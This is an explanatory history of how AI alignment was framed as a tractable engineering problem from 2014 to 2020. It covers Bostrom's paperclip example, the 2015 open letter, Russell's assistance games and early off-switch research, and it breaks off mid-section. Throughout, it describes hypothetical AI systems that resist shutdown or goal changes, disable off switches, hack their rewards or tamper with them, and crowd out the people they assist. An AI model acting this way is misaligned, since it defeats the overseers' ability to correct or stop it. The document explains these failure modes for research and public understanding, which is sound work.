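# How researchers presented AI alignment as a solvable engineering problem, 2014 to 2020

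## The public warnings of 2014 and the problem researchers described

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. It is part of AI safety, the wider research field of preventing harm from AI. Before 2014, few people outside a handful of institutes and online forums had heard of either. That year, several famous scientists and businessmen publicly warned that advanced AI might end human life. Over the next six years, a small group of AI researchers presented this danger as a technical problem that engineers could start working on immediately. Their main examples of this work were building machines that learn people's preferences and machines that people can still correct or switch off.

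### A machine told to make paperclips

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard illustration of the problem in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagined a superintelligence, a machine that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. A well-meaning team of programmers mistakenly gives it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then growing stretches of space into paperclip factories. The machine does this without malice, because its goal includes nothing besides making more paperclips, and people and cities contain material it can use.

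In an interview eleven years later, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) explained why people couldn't simply switch the machine off. It would make fewer paperclips if they did, so its goal gives it a reason to stop them. He argued that most other goals would have similar results. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, connect this argument to the researcher Stephen Omohundro, who had proposed that goal-seeking systems would tend to preserve themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, because these help with almost any task.

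Giving the machine a more limited goal can also fail. Burden and colleagues consider a machine told to make one million paperclips and then shut down safely. It can never be quite certain that it has made a million. Each recount raises the probability a little, so a machine that maximises this probability has a reason to turn the planet into equipment for counting paperclips. A more intelligent machine would not necessarily see that the task is silly. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the conjecture that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal.

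All this assumes a machine that maximises something, which was an ordinary way to build AI in 2014. Programmers give a system an objective, also called a reward function, to maximise. In reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards whatever behaviour earns the most reward, regardless of anything the programmers left out of the reward function.

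*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) gives a more everyday example than the paperclips, taken from the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig. A robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. If the room holds one bag of dirt, cleaning it up once earns one bag's worth of reward, but cleaning up the same dirt ten times, dumping it out in between, earns ten. The programmers wanted a clean floor but rewarded the amount of dirt cleaned up.

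There is a large gap between the vacuum cleaner example and the end of the world. Burden and colleagues point out that humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously maximise anything, and that it is unclear whether a generally intelligent machine would have to. The paperclip story is best read as an illustration of how a goal can go wrong in a very powerful system, but it is a poor forecast of what any particular system will do.

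### From a newspaper article to "summoning the demon"

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent ran an article by Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark of MIT and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. It was headlined *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* and was prompted by a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They wrote that machines with superhuman intelligence could keep improving their own design, outsmart financial markets and develop weapons that people could not understand. They said the effects of AI would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

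The four then wrote that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly reply that it would leave the lights on, yet this was more or less its response to AI. They found "little serious research" outside four small non-profit institutes. A few days later, a notice from the University of Cambridge (2014) described the article as a call for more research on the possible risks. That is a fair reading, but the article named only the institutes and did not suggest any research topics to readers who wanted to help.

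Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a *New York Times* best-seller. It discusses at length how people could control a superintelligence, which Bostrom calls the control problem. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long profile in *The New Yorker*, Khatchadourian (2015) described Bostrom's central concern as an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI gains the ability to improve itself and soon exceeds the human brain by many orders of magnitude. Khatchadourian also quoted the book's best-known image, which compares people facing this prospect to small children playing with a bomb. Later in the same passage, quoted by Chace in *Book review*, Bostrom says that people must bring "all our human resourcefulness to bear on its solution". The publisher's description of *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) also presents the explosion as an engineering problem, that of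 how one could achieve "a controlled detonation". In the 2014 interview, Bostrom said that nobody yet knew how to give a machine a truly beneficial goal, and that the only progress so far was knowing that several plausible approaches would fail.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter in August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October he took questions at an MIT aeronautics conference, and one of his answers was widely reported. *Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* (Miriam Kramer, Live Science, 2014) reports that Musk guessed AI was probably the biggest existential threat, meaning a threat to the survival of humanity. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour national and international regulation. He added that "with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon", and compared this to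 stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but fails.

Kedmey (2014) put Musk's metaphor in the headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, and his call for regulation in one sentence near the end. The metaphor leaves very little for an engineer to do, since the person in the story who believes he has a technique for controlling the demon is a fool. In December, Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", as *Is Stephen Hawking right?* in The Conversation recounts.

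Some people working on the subject found this coverage misleading. One was Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors had named. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, Muehlhauser (2014) wrote that human extinction would be a side effect of a machine using all available resources for its goals, and that the worry had nothing to do with a machine waking up and turning on its makers. He also cited a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, who put the probability of an "existential catastrophe" from human-level AI at 8% on average and gave 40% to an outcome that was "on balance good". The scientists thus considered catastrophe possible but less likely than not, which hardly supports Musk's tone, though 8% is a high probability for such an outcome.

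### The open letter of January 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit with Tegmark as its president, brought AI researchers together at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). It was dated 11 January and its signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Thousands more people signed later.

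The letter shares a sentence, almost word for word, with the newspaper article of the previous May. Both texts call the potential benefits of AI huge because "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence", and both raise the prospect of ending disease and poverty. Hawking and his co-authors went on to write that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The letter went on to say that it was important to research how to reap the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". It does not use the words "risk", "danger" or "extinction". Instead, it states that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and that there are concrete research directions "that can be pursued today".

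The attached research priorities supplied what the article had lacked. Russell and Tegmark drafted the first version with Daniel Dewey, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Much of the document concerns the near future: jobs, liability for driverless cars, autonomous weapons, privacy. For the computer science the drafters used four headings:

- Verification asks whether the engineers built the system right.
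- Validity asks whether they built the right system.
- Security concerns manipulation by outsiders.
- Control asks whether people can still fix a system that they built wrong.

Alignment falls mostly under validity. The drafters explained that a proof of an AI system's correctness shows that if its environment satisfies assumptions φ, its behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The system can still do harm if φ is false in the real world, or if ψ is the wrong requirement, as with the vacuum cleaner. No proof can rule out a wrong ψ, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

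The drafters doubted that anyone could write down human values in full over the long term. They noted that even a literal rendering of a body of law was far beyond the techniques of the day. They also expected that very capable reinforcement learners would try to manipulate their own reward signals. They therefore proposed research on systems that learn values while running. They wrote that inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers the objective a person's observed behaviour seems to serve, "may offer a viable approach", and that work on systems that do not resist shutdown or correction "appears tractable and useful". They were more doubtful about some other problems, including proofs about systems that rewrite themselves, where they wrote that it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome the obstacle.

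The drafters also asked readers to believe rather little about the danger. They compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying as long as the chance of a fire is not negligible. This helps explain the range of people who signed, including Hawking, Musk and Bostrom, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and the neural-network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, also signed, though according to Khatchadourian he called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". (Andrew Ng, another leading researcher, compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.) A signature on the letter is good evidence that someone favoured the research, but weak evidence that they feared extinction.

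Four days after the letter, Musk announced a $10 million donation for research along the same lines, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The press, however, repeated the older warnings. Tegmark (2015), in *Let's Get Prepared!*, complained that within a day the media had called the letter "apocalyptic" and a warning "of a robot uprising". He preferred to compare AI to fire, which people learned to make before they developed extinguishers and safety codes. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, surveyed the British press and described coverage in 2015 as increasingly alarmist. But she looked for articles containing the phrase "existential risk", a search that favours alarmist coverage and can easily miss reports of a letter that never used the phrase.

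### Framing and three separate claims

The article and the letter differed in what communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined this as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, and what it omits may matter as much as what it includes.

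Musk's answer at MIT and the open letter differ on the problem, its cause, how to judge the people involved, and the remedy. Musk described a threat to human existence, caused by people's confidence that they could control AI. He thought they risked doing "something very foolish", and he proposed regulation. The letter's signatories described pitfalls on the way to great benefits. They traced these to a field that had concentrated on making AI capable and had mostly stayed neutral about its purpose. They blamed nobody and proposed research. The letter does not mention regulation, although the attached priorities include questions about policy.

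Framing need not involve deceit, and Entman noted that people often do it unknowingly. As an example, he cited a well-known experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the experimenters described a programme as saving 200 of them, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble with the same expected result; when they described the same programme as letting 400 die, 22% did. But frames do not always work, and Entman warned that finding one in a text does not prove that it influenced the audience. Showing that the engineering frame influenced funding or people would require separate evidence of those effects.

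Calling alignment a solvable engineering problem can mean that the problem is real, that researchers can make progress on it now, or that a known method will solve it. The second claim is that alignment is tractable, meaning that more work can be expected to bring results. A tractable problem can still be very hard and far from solved, as cancer is. The third claim is reassurance, because it gives the audience a reason to worry less.

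People held these claims separately. Etzioni signed a call for research while dismissing the fear of intelligent machines. Musk described AI as a demon, a real threat beyond anyone's control. Muehlhauser thought the threat was real and that research could start at once, but he left open how hard it would be. He wrote that AI risk was perhaps where the study of ozone-damaging chemicals had been in 1980, shortly before the world dealt with them, or perhaps where climate science had been in 1975. The philosopher Nicholas Agar was more reassuring in *Don't worry about superintelligence*, a reply to Bostrom. He argued that it is rational to proceed on the assumption that people will solve the control problem, though this assumption does not provide a method for solving it.

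Claims of tractability sound like reassurance but have the opposite effect on an audience. Tegmark used tractability as a reason to hurry when he wrote of the research problems that "because they are hard, we need to start working on them now". Someone who believes that the remedy already exists has no such reason. Researchers, press officers and headline writers made many statements about alignment over the following years, and each can be sorted by which of the three claims it makes. Sometimes the category depends on a single word, as in the January 2015 statement that inverse reinforcement learning "may offer a viable approach", which would be a promise without the "may".

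## Stuart Russell's case for machines that learn what people want

Stuart Russell helped draft the research priorities of January 2015, and he spent the following years on one of their suggestions, that a machine could learn what people want by watching them. Wolchover (2020) recounts how he came to the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem*. In 2014, while on sabbatical in Paris, Russell was riding the metro to a choir rehearsal when it occurred to him that the purpose of AI ought to be the overall quality of human experience. He did not yet know how a machine could tell what improved that experience. He thought of an answer a few months later, while talking to Nick Bostrom at a meeting in the German foreign ministry. A machine that was unsure what people preferred could find out through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique Russell had introduced in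 1998.

### What a robot can learn from a cup of coffee

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. The system observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. Russell gave an example in an April 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. A domestic robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up "some brown round things in a very noisy machine" and do something complicated with steam and milk, after which the owner seems happy. The robot should infer that its owner values coffee in the morning.

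A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how the inference works. The robot starts with two hypotheses, that its owner values morning coffee and that she doesn't, and gives each a probability of 0.5. It also needs a model of her behavior, say that she makes coffee on 90% of mornings if she values it and on 10% if she doesn't (she may have guests). The robot then sees her make coffee. The probability that she values coffee and makes it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the probability that she doesn't value it but makes it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The robot's new probability that she values coffee is therefore 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. This would rise to about 0.99 if she made coffee again the next morning, and return to 0.5 if she didn't.

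A real system compares many candidate reward functions instead of two hypotheses, but the method is the same. It calculates how a person with each set of preferences would probably act, then gives more weight to the candidates that make the observed behaviour likely.

The robot's conclusion depends heavily on the 0.9 and the 0.1, which are assumptions about how closely the owner's behaviour follows her preferences. If the robot assumed that she made coffee on half of all mornings whatever her preferences, watching her would teach it nothing about them. If it swapped the two numbers, treating her as someone who usually does the opposite of what she values, the same cup of coffee would lower its belief from 0.5 to 0.1.

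### The assistance game

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague (2016) explained two flaws in using plain inverse reinforcement learning to build a helpful machine. The obvious flaw is that a robot that adopts the reward function of an owner who wants coffee will want coffee for itself. The other is that the technique assumes the owner acts as if the robot weren't there. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A person who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where she keeps the spare beans, and the robot would ask what the button with the steam symbol does.

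Their alternative, which researchers now usually call an assistance game, has two players, a human and a robot. At the start, chance picks a state of the world and a parameter θ that encodes what the person wants. The person sees θ and the robot does not, though both know how probable each value of θ was. At every step the two players see the current state s and choose their actions, a<sup>H</sup> for the human and a<sup>R</sup> for the robot. They see each other's choice, and both receive the same reward:

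R(s, a<sup>H</sup>, a<sup>R</sup>; θ)

The world then moves to a new state, and the players choose again. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less than earlier ones.

The robot's reward is the same as the person's. Nobody has to program the robot to learn about θ, because doing so increases its reward, and the person has the same reason to teach it.

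The best strategies for two cooperating players who each hold private information are, in general, extremely hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is exponentially easier to solve because its only private information is θ. It reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem with a single decision-maker who cannot see everything relevant. The robot therefore doesn't need a full history of what the person has done, only the current state and the probabilities it assigns to possible values of θ.

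They also proved that the best way to teach a robot can differ from the best way to act alone. In their example, a person makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, and two staples are worth 1.02 to her against 1.00 for a mixed pair. But if she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. She does better by giving up 0.02 at first to show the robot that she values both items almost equally. A robot that assumes people always make the item they like best will therefore misread people who are trying to teach it.

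In the simulated experiments, a program playing the human steered a robot around a grid on which some places were worth more than others, and the robot then had to act alone. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that headed for the best spot and stayed there. It did best when it assumed the human was rational to an intermediate degree, because a robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from watching, and one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many preferences that would lead to the same perfect route.

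These results are about ideal players. Computing the best pair of strategies requires assuming that the person and the robot can agree on a plan in advance, which the researchers called "clearly infeasible in reality". They ended by recommending "machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". They presented this as a belief about where the best solution lay, and had not shown that any machine would do it. In the terms of the previous section, it is a claim that the problem is tractable. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later made some progress by cutting the computation by a further exponential factor and dropping the requirement that the human be perfectly rational.

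### "Provably aligned" and the cat in the oven

Russell began making the case publicly before the game existed. In the 2015 interview, Quanta Magazine asked him what he meant by AI that was "provably aligned" with human values. He called the phrase "deliberately provocative", because it joined proof to something that might always stay a little mysterious. He then described a more modest goal. Since people reveal their values in their behaviour, he hoped to prove that a machine could learn most of them, with "some bits and pieces left in the corners". If the machine had the basics right, he said, one should be able to show that it "cannot be very harmful". He didn't claim to have such a proof.

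Russell was open about the obstacles. He said it would be fairly easy to prove that DeepMind's Atari-playing program could never change its goal of raising the score, but only because the program acts entirely inside the game. It is harder to prove that a machine with a robot arm will never tamper with whatever produces its score. Alan Turing also showed that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This means that if an AI system can rewrite itself into any program at all, nobody can prove that all its possible successors will behave well. The most promising work Russell could point to came from fields like air traffic control, where a theorem that no planes will collide holds in the real world as long as real planes accelerate within the limits the theorem assumes. He also raised the question of whether more intelligent machines would need ever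 more accurate values, and said he didn't yet know the answer.

The most reassuring part of the interview was Russell's claim that there is "a huge economic incentive to get it right". He gave the example of a domestic robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and might put the cat in the oven. After one or two incidents like this, nobody would buy domestic robots. This is a reason to expect companies to pay for a method of preventing such mistakes, though it doesn't supply one. Russell repeated the argument in most of his later appearances.

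The argument is strongest for failures that customers notice and blame on the product, such as a robot cooking a cat, which would ruin the company that sold the robot. It is much weaker where the wrong objective is profitable. Wolchover opened her article with an example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm. YouTube wanted to maximise viewing time, and users and computer scientists noticed that the algorithm seemed to do this by recommending more and more extreme videos.

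### How the press covered a new centre at Berkeley

In August 2016 Berkeley opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) under Russell's direction, funded mostly by a grant from Open Philanthropy, then the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Jeffrey Norris announced the center for the university in a Berkeley News article on 29 August (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In the article, Russell dismissed the evil robots of science fiction and asked for "cast-iron formal proofs". Norris added that the researchers did not expect the task to be easy.

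The "cast-iron formal proofs" were a standard the centre hoped to meet, though a hurried reader could think it already had them. The standard was very demanding, since engineers in most fields settle for tests and safety margins. The theorems about assistance games, which had appeared two months before, fell far short of it. Norris's readers learned that the problem was real, that researchers had a way to work on it and that the work would be hard. Dismissing evil robots removed one fear, but Russell's own worry had never depended on machines being malicious.

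The Los Angeles Times covered the launch two days later. Khan (2016), in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?*, paired it with a new centre at the University of Southern California that planned to use existing AI on social problems such as homelessness. She kept much of the substance, including what Russell called the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then starved. She also described machines that learn people's values by watching them, and included Russell's caution that people don't always act on their values. Her only reference to formal proof was the phrase "a mathematical framework". Russell told her he wanted to know how to design AI systems "so that you are guaranteed to be happy with the outcomes". This is again an aim, though readers will remember the word "guaranteed".

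Khan also mentioned the warnings of Hawking, Gates and Musk about the overthrow of humanity, but wrote that experts saw this prospect "nowhere on the horizon". Her reassurance rests on the danger being far off rather than on any remedy. The article gives the impression that the centre would solve a communication problem with helpful machines while other people worried about catastrophe.

Carmichael wrote in *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse*, an article for the online magazine Inverse, that Berkeley had joined the institutions trying to stop "malevolent artificial intelligence from destroying humanity", although Russell had ruled out malevolence. The military part of the headline came from an interview with Bart Selman, a Cornell professor who was working with the centre. Carmichael asked him to adopt "a doomsayer perspective" and name the most likely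 disaster, and Selman named an arms race in autonomous weapons. The article does not mention the centre's main idea, learning from human behaviour, or proofs.

In the interview under this headline, Selman was more reassuring than Russell had been. He said that with proper precautions and research "we can really align the interests" of people and machines, that the researchers believed this was feasible, and that many of them felt the risk was "manageable". People who read the interview would probably have come away calmer than Norris's readers, though the headline alone would have frightened them more.

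The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2015 letter, congratulated Russell on its website, where Conn (2016) wrote in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that researchers would train AI systems with "novel methods to understand what a human really wants". This describes the research plan accurately, but it presents something Russell regarded as an open problem as something that would happen. The shift is small, and it was made by a supporter of the work rather than a reporter.

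### The talk, the interview and the book

Russell (2017) reached a much larger audience with *3 principles for creating safer AI*, a talk at the TED conference that introduced what he called the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to a more intelligent species, ours, and it has not gone well for gorillas. He said the only sure way to avoid their position would be to stop doing AI, which he rejected because of its benefits and "because I'm an AI researcher". He then attributed the danger to machines with fixed objectives. A robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

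Russell's remedy was the assistance game, which he presented as three principles, without the mathematics. The robot's only objective is to realise human values, it doesn't know what those values are, and it learns about them mainly by observing human choices. Russell said that with "suitable use of Greek symbols", one can prove that such a robot is "provably beneficial" and that people are better off with it than without it.

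Of all Russell's statements in these years, this one is the easiest to mistake for a claim that the problem is solved. The theorem is about a small mathematical game with an off switch, and Russell said right afterwards that it was "a very simple example" and a first step. Later in the talk he said he didn't expect a quick solution. "The real difficulties, in fact, are us," he told the audience, because people are sometimes nasty, can't think everything through and want different things. An assistant that serves only its owner might delay the secretary-general's plane to save a wedding anniversary. One that weighs everybody equally might refuse to cook dinner because people in South Sudan need help more. He also gave two reasons for optimism, the market and the huge written record of "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it". The host, Chris Anderson, seems to have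 understood that the work was unfinished, since he told Russell that he really hoped "you figure this out for us".

On Russell's page, TED said his talk would explain how to harness superintelligent AI while "preventing the catastrophe of robotic takeover". CHAI's *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), the description on the centre's own site, is nearly identical but refers instead to "ensuring strategically super-human systems are not used in ways we'd regret". The centre's wording is calmer but no more accurate. It describes people misusing AI, whereas Russell had been talking about machines that resist interference because their makers gave them the wrong objective. Both versions keep his central idea, "robots with uncertainty".

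A year later Russell gave an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a collection of conversations between the writer Martin Ford and leading AI researchers. The researchers could revise their answers before publication, so Russell's qualifications are presumably deliberate. He called a machine's uncertainty about human objectives "the margin of safety that we require". He said one could show that machines with this uncertainty are provably beneficial, "at least in a simplified mathematical framework", and that this suggested "there may be a way of conceiving of AI" with much better safety properties. He said researchers were only scratching the surface, but the early work seemed productive and he was "reasonably optimistic". Even with a complete solution, he warned, someone might choose not to use it, and people might hand over so much of their thinking to machines that they could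 never get it back.

In the same interview he was scathing about researchers who saw no danger. He had collected 25 to 30 of their arguments and thought none of them made sense. He also made safety sound almost routine by comparing AI to civil engineering. Civil engineers do not boast of designing bridges that stay up, he argued, because staying up is part of what "bridge" means, and an AI system that people cannot control is likewise "just not good AI". He put it more briefly in his slides for a later talk, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019): "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI". This was a clever way to address colleagues who thought safety was somebody else's subject. But civil engineers already knew how to build a bridge that stays up, while in 2018 nobody knew how to build the machine Russell was describing. The slides also contain his boldest wording, that provably beneficial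 AI "is possible and desirable", with no "may". In them he also called for continuing theoretical work.

Wolchover reports the three principles as they appear in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The machine should aim only to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the "ultimate source of information" about them.

Since the TED talk, Russell had replaced "values" with "preferences", which sounds less like a moral code for machines, and he now described observation of human choices as the ultimate source of information rather than the primary one. He did not play down the danger. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, published *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, which Russell had adapted from a chapter, and illustrated it with a robot hand holding a human skull.

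Wolchover's own article is the most careful coverage from these years. She wrote that the new approach might "potentially solve" the alignment problem and that it remained to be seen whether Russell's principles would lead to a bright future. Yoshua Bengio told her that deep learning could achieve what Russell wanted, but that more research was needed. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, credited Russell's team with clarifying the problem and helping to "spec out what the desired behavior is like". Engineers would still have to work out how to build a system that behaves that way.

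### What behaviour cannot reveal

Russell had known for almost twenty years about one difficulty with the third principle, which is that any given behaviour always fits many reward functions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) begins by describing all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is the best possible. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which fits making coffee because no behaviour is better than any other. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which action is best. Some of it shrinks as the robot watches the person in more situations, provided that she always acts in her own best interest.

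People don't, however. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, found an ambiguity that no amount of watching removes. They divided a person into two parts: a reward function R, which is what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, π, is the result of applying the planner to the reward:

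p(R) = π

The two authors assumed that the robot already knew the person's policy, π, perfectly and so could predict everything she would do. It still could not work out her reward function, R, because for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour the robot sees.

The owner who makes coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes. She may instead detest coffee and reliably do whatever is worst for her, or she may want nothing and make coffee by reflex. All three explanations predict the same behavior. In the earlier calculation, the robot could tell a coffee lover from a coffee hater only because someone had told it which one to assign 0.9 and which one 0.1.

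When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether it would help here, measuring an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning a coffee lover who pursues her wants into a coffee hater who thwarts them takes only two minus signs, one in front of the reward and one in front of the planner, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The reflex explanation is even simpler, because it only has to describe the behaviour, whereas the true account has to describe the person's wants and her biases separately. A robot that preferred simple explanations would therefore tend to prefer wrong ones. The argument isn't fully rigorous, since it assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition.

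The robot therefore needs what the authors call normative assumptions, about what counts as a mistake and what counts as a preference, and it cannot get these from observation alone. They compared this to David Hume's point that you cannot derive how things ought to be solely from a description of how they are. They did not think the problem was hopeless, because people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree. People must therefore share some of these assumptions, and designers might be able to build them in. Existing methods also work well on many narrow tasks. But the result rules out a strong reading of Russell's third principle, in which the machine could eventually learn what people prefer from their behaviour alone.

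Russell never claimed that people were rational. In the TED talk, he pointed out that the Go champion Lee Sedol had played moves that lost him the game, though Lee obviously hadn't wanted to lose. To understand such moves, a machine would need a model of human thinking with all its limits, which Russell called "very complicated" but "something that we can work on understanding". This is a reasonable answer as far as it goes, and another claim that the problem is tractable. Go is an easy case, however, because the rules define what the players are trying to achieve, so everyone can recognise a losing move as an error. It is harder to tell whether somebody who eats cake at midnight is making a mistake or just likes cake.

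He also had an answer to the worry that machines would learn bad behaviour from bad people. A robot that sees a passport official take bribes to pay for his children's schooling would help him pay the school rather than take bribes itself. Russell told Wolchover his gut feeling was that programmers could give less weight to harmful preferences, such as those of people who enjoy hurting others. The Future of Life Institute slides propose to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. Most people would probably approve, but a designer who does this is deciding which preferences deserve to count. Armstrong and Mindermann said that this kind of normative assumption was unavoidable.

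By January 2020, Russell himself had named irrationality as one of two major challenges. The other was that preferences change, sometimes within minutes and sometimes because a machine has changed them. As part of a research agenda, he suggested that machines might learn people's preferences about how their own preferences should change. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a later talk on provably beneficial AI, describes him as still optimistic that human-level AI would benefit humanity.

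### Assistance games after 2020

Few developers took up assistance games. The companies that build AI assistants instead adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on rewards predicted from people's choices between its outputs. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), on which Russell was again a co-author, gave two reasons why researchers had neglected assistance games. Planning while unsure of the goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and the method requires an accurate model of how people behave. Earlier studies were limited to fewer than twenty possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

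The team also tried a far larger problem, a version of the building game Minecraft in which a person builds a house from a blueprint that the AI assistant cannot see. The assistant has to work out what to build by watching, and there are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. The team's method, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to predict both the hidden blueprint and the person's next moves, then searches ahead through possible actions, much as a chess program does. With a simulated human builder, it placed about 26% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert placed about 3% and barely reduced the builder's actions.

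It also worked with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person knocked out one block, it would remove the other extra blocks. Russell had been describing this kind of behaviour since 2015, and no one had programmed it in directly.

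The experiment also shows how important the shared reward is. The team tried to help the standard method by rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed correctly itself. They warned that this "could be dangerous", because an assistant with that reward gains by preventing the person from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

Laidlaw and colleagues concluded that assistance games are "a tractable framework" for training assistants in complex environments. That is a fair conclusion about the computational obstacle, but the obstacle that Armstrong and Mindermann described hardly arose in the Minecraft experiments. The experimenters chose each house and showed the builder its blueprint, so they did not have to work out whether she really wanted it. The team did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, which they thought unsuited to the game, and they left chatbots to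 future work. They suggested that one language model could play a user with a hidden task and another could judge the result. The assistant would have an incentive to ask questions until it understood the task.

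## Off switches and the promise of human control

When Russell told his TED audience that one could prove a robot beneficial, he was relying on a small mathematical game about an off switch. Newspapers had already reported, in June 2016, that Google was building a "big red button" for shutting down dangerous AI. In the work behind both the talk and the news reports, researchers assumed that the machine has a switch and asked what a machine that learns or plans would do about it.

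### A robot that learns to stay out of the rain

The big red button came from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford. The paper described a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because its owners care more about the boxes outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

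The person shuts the robot down only to keep it dry and doesn't mean to teach it anything, but the robot's learning algorithm treats the shutdowns as part of the job. By the same process, a robot that could reach its own off button might learn to disable it.

The two researchers proposed temporarily overriding the robot's choice of action, for example by making it stop or step back from a cliff. They called a learner safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

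Some learners already have this property. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After every step, each algorithm moves its estimate towards a target. The target is the reward r just received plus the value of the next situation s′, multiplied by a factor γ below 1 because later rewards count for less:

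- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any available action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

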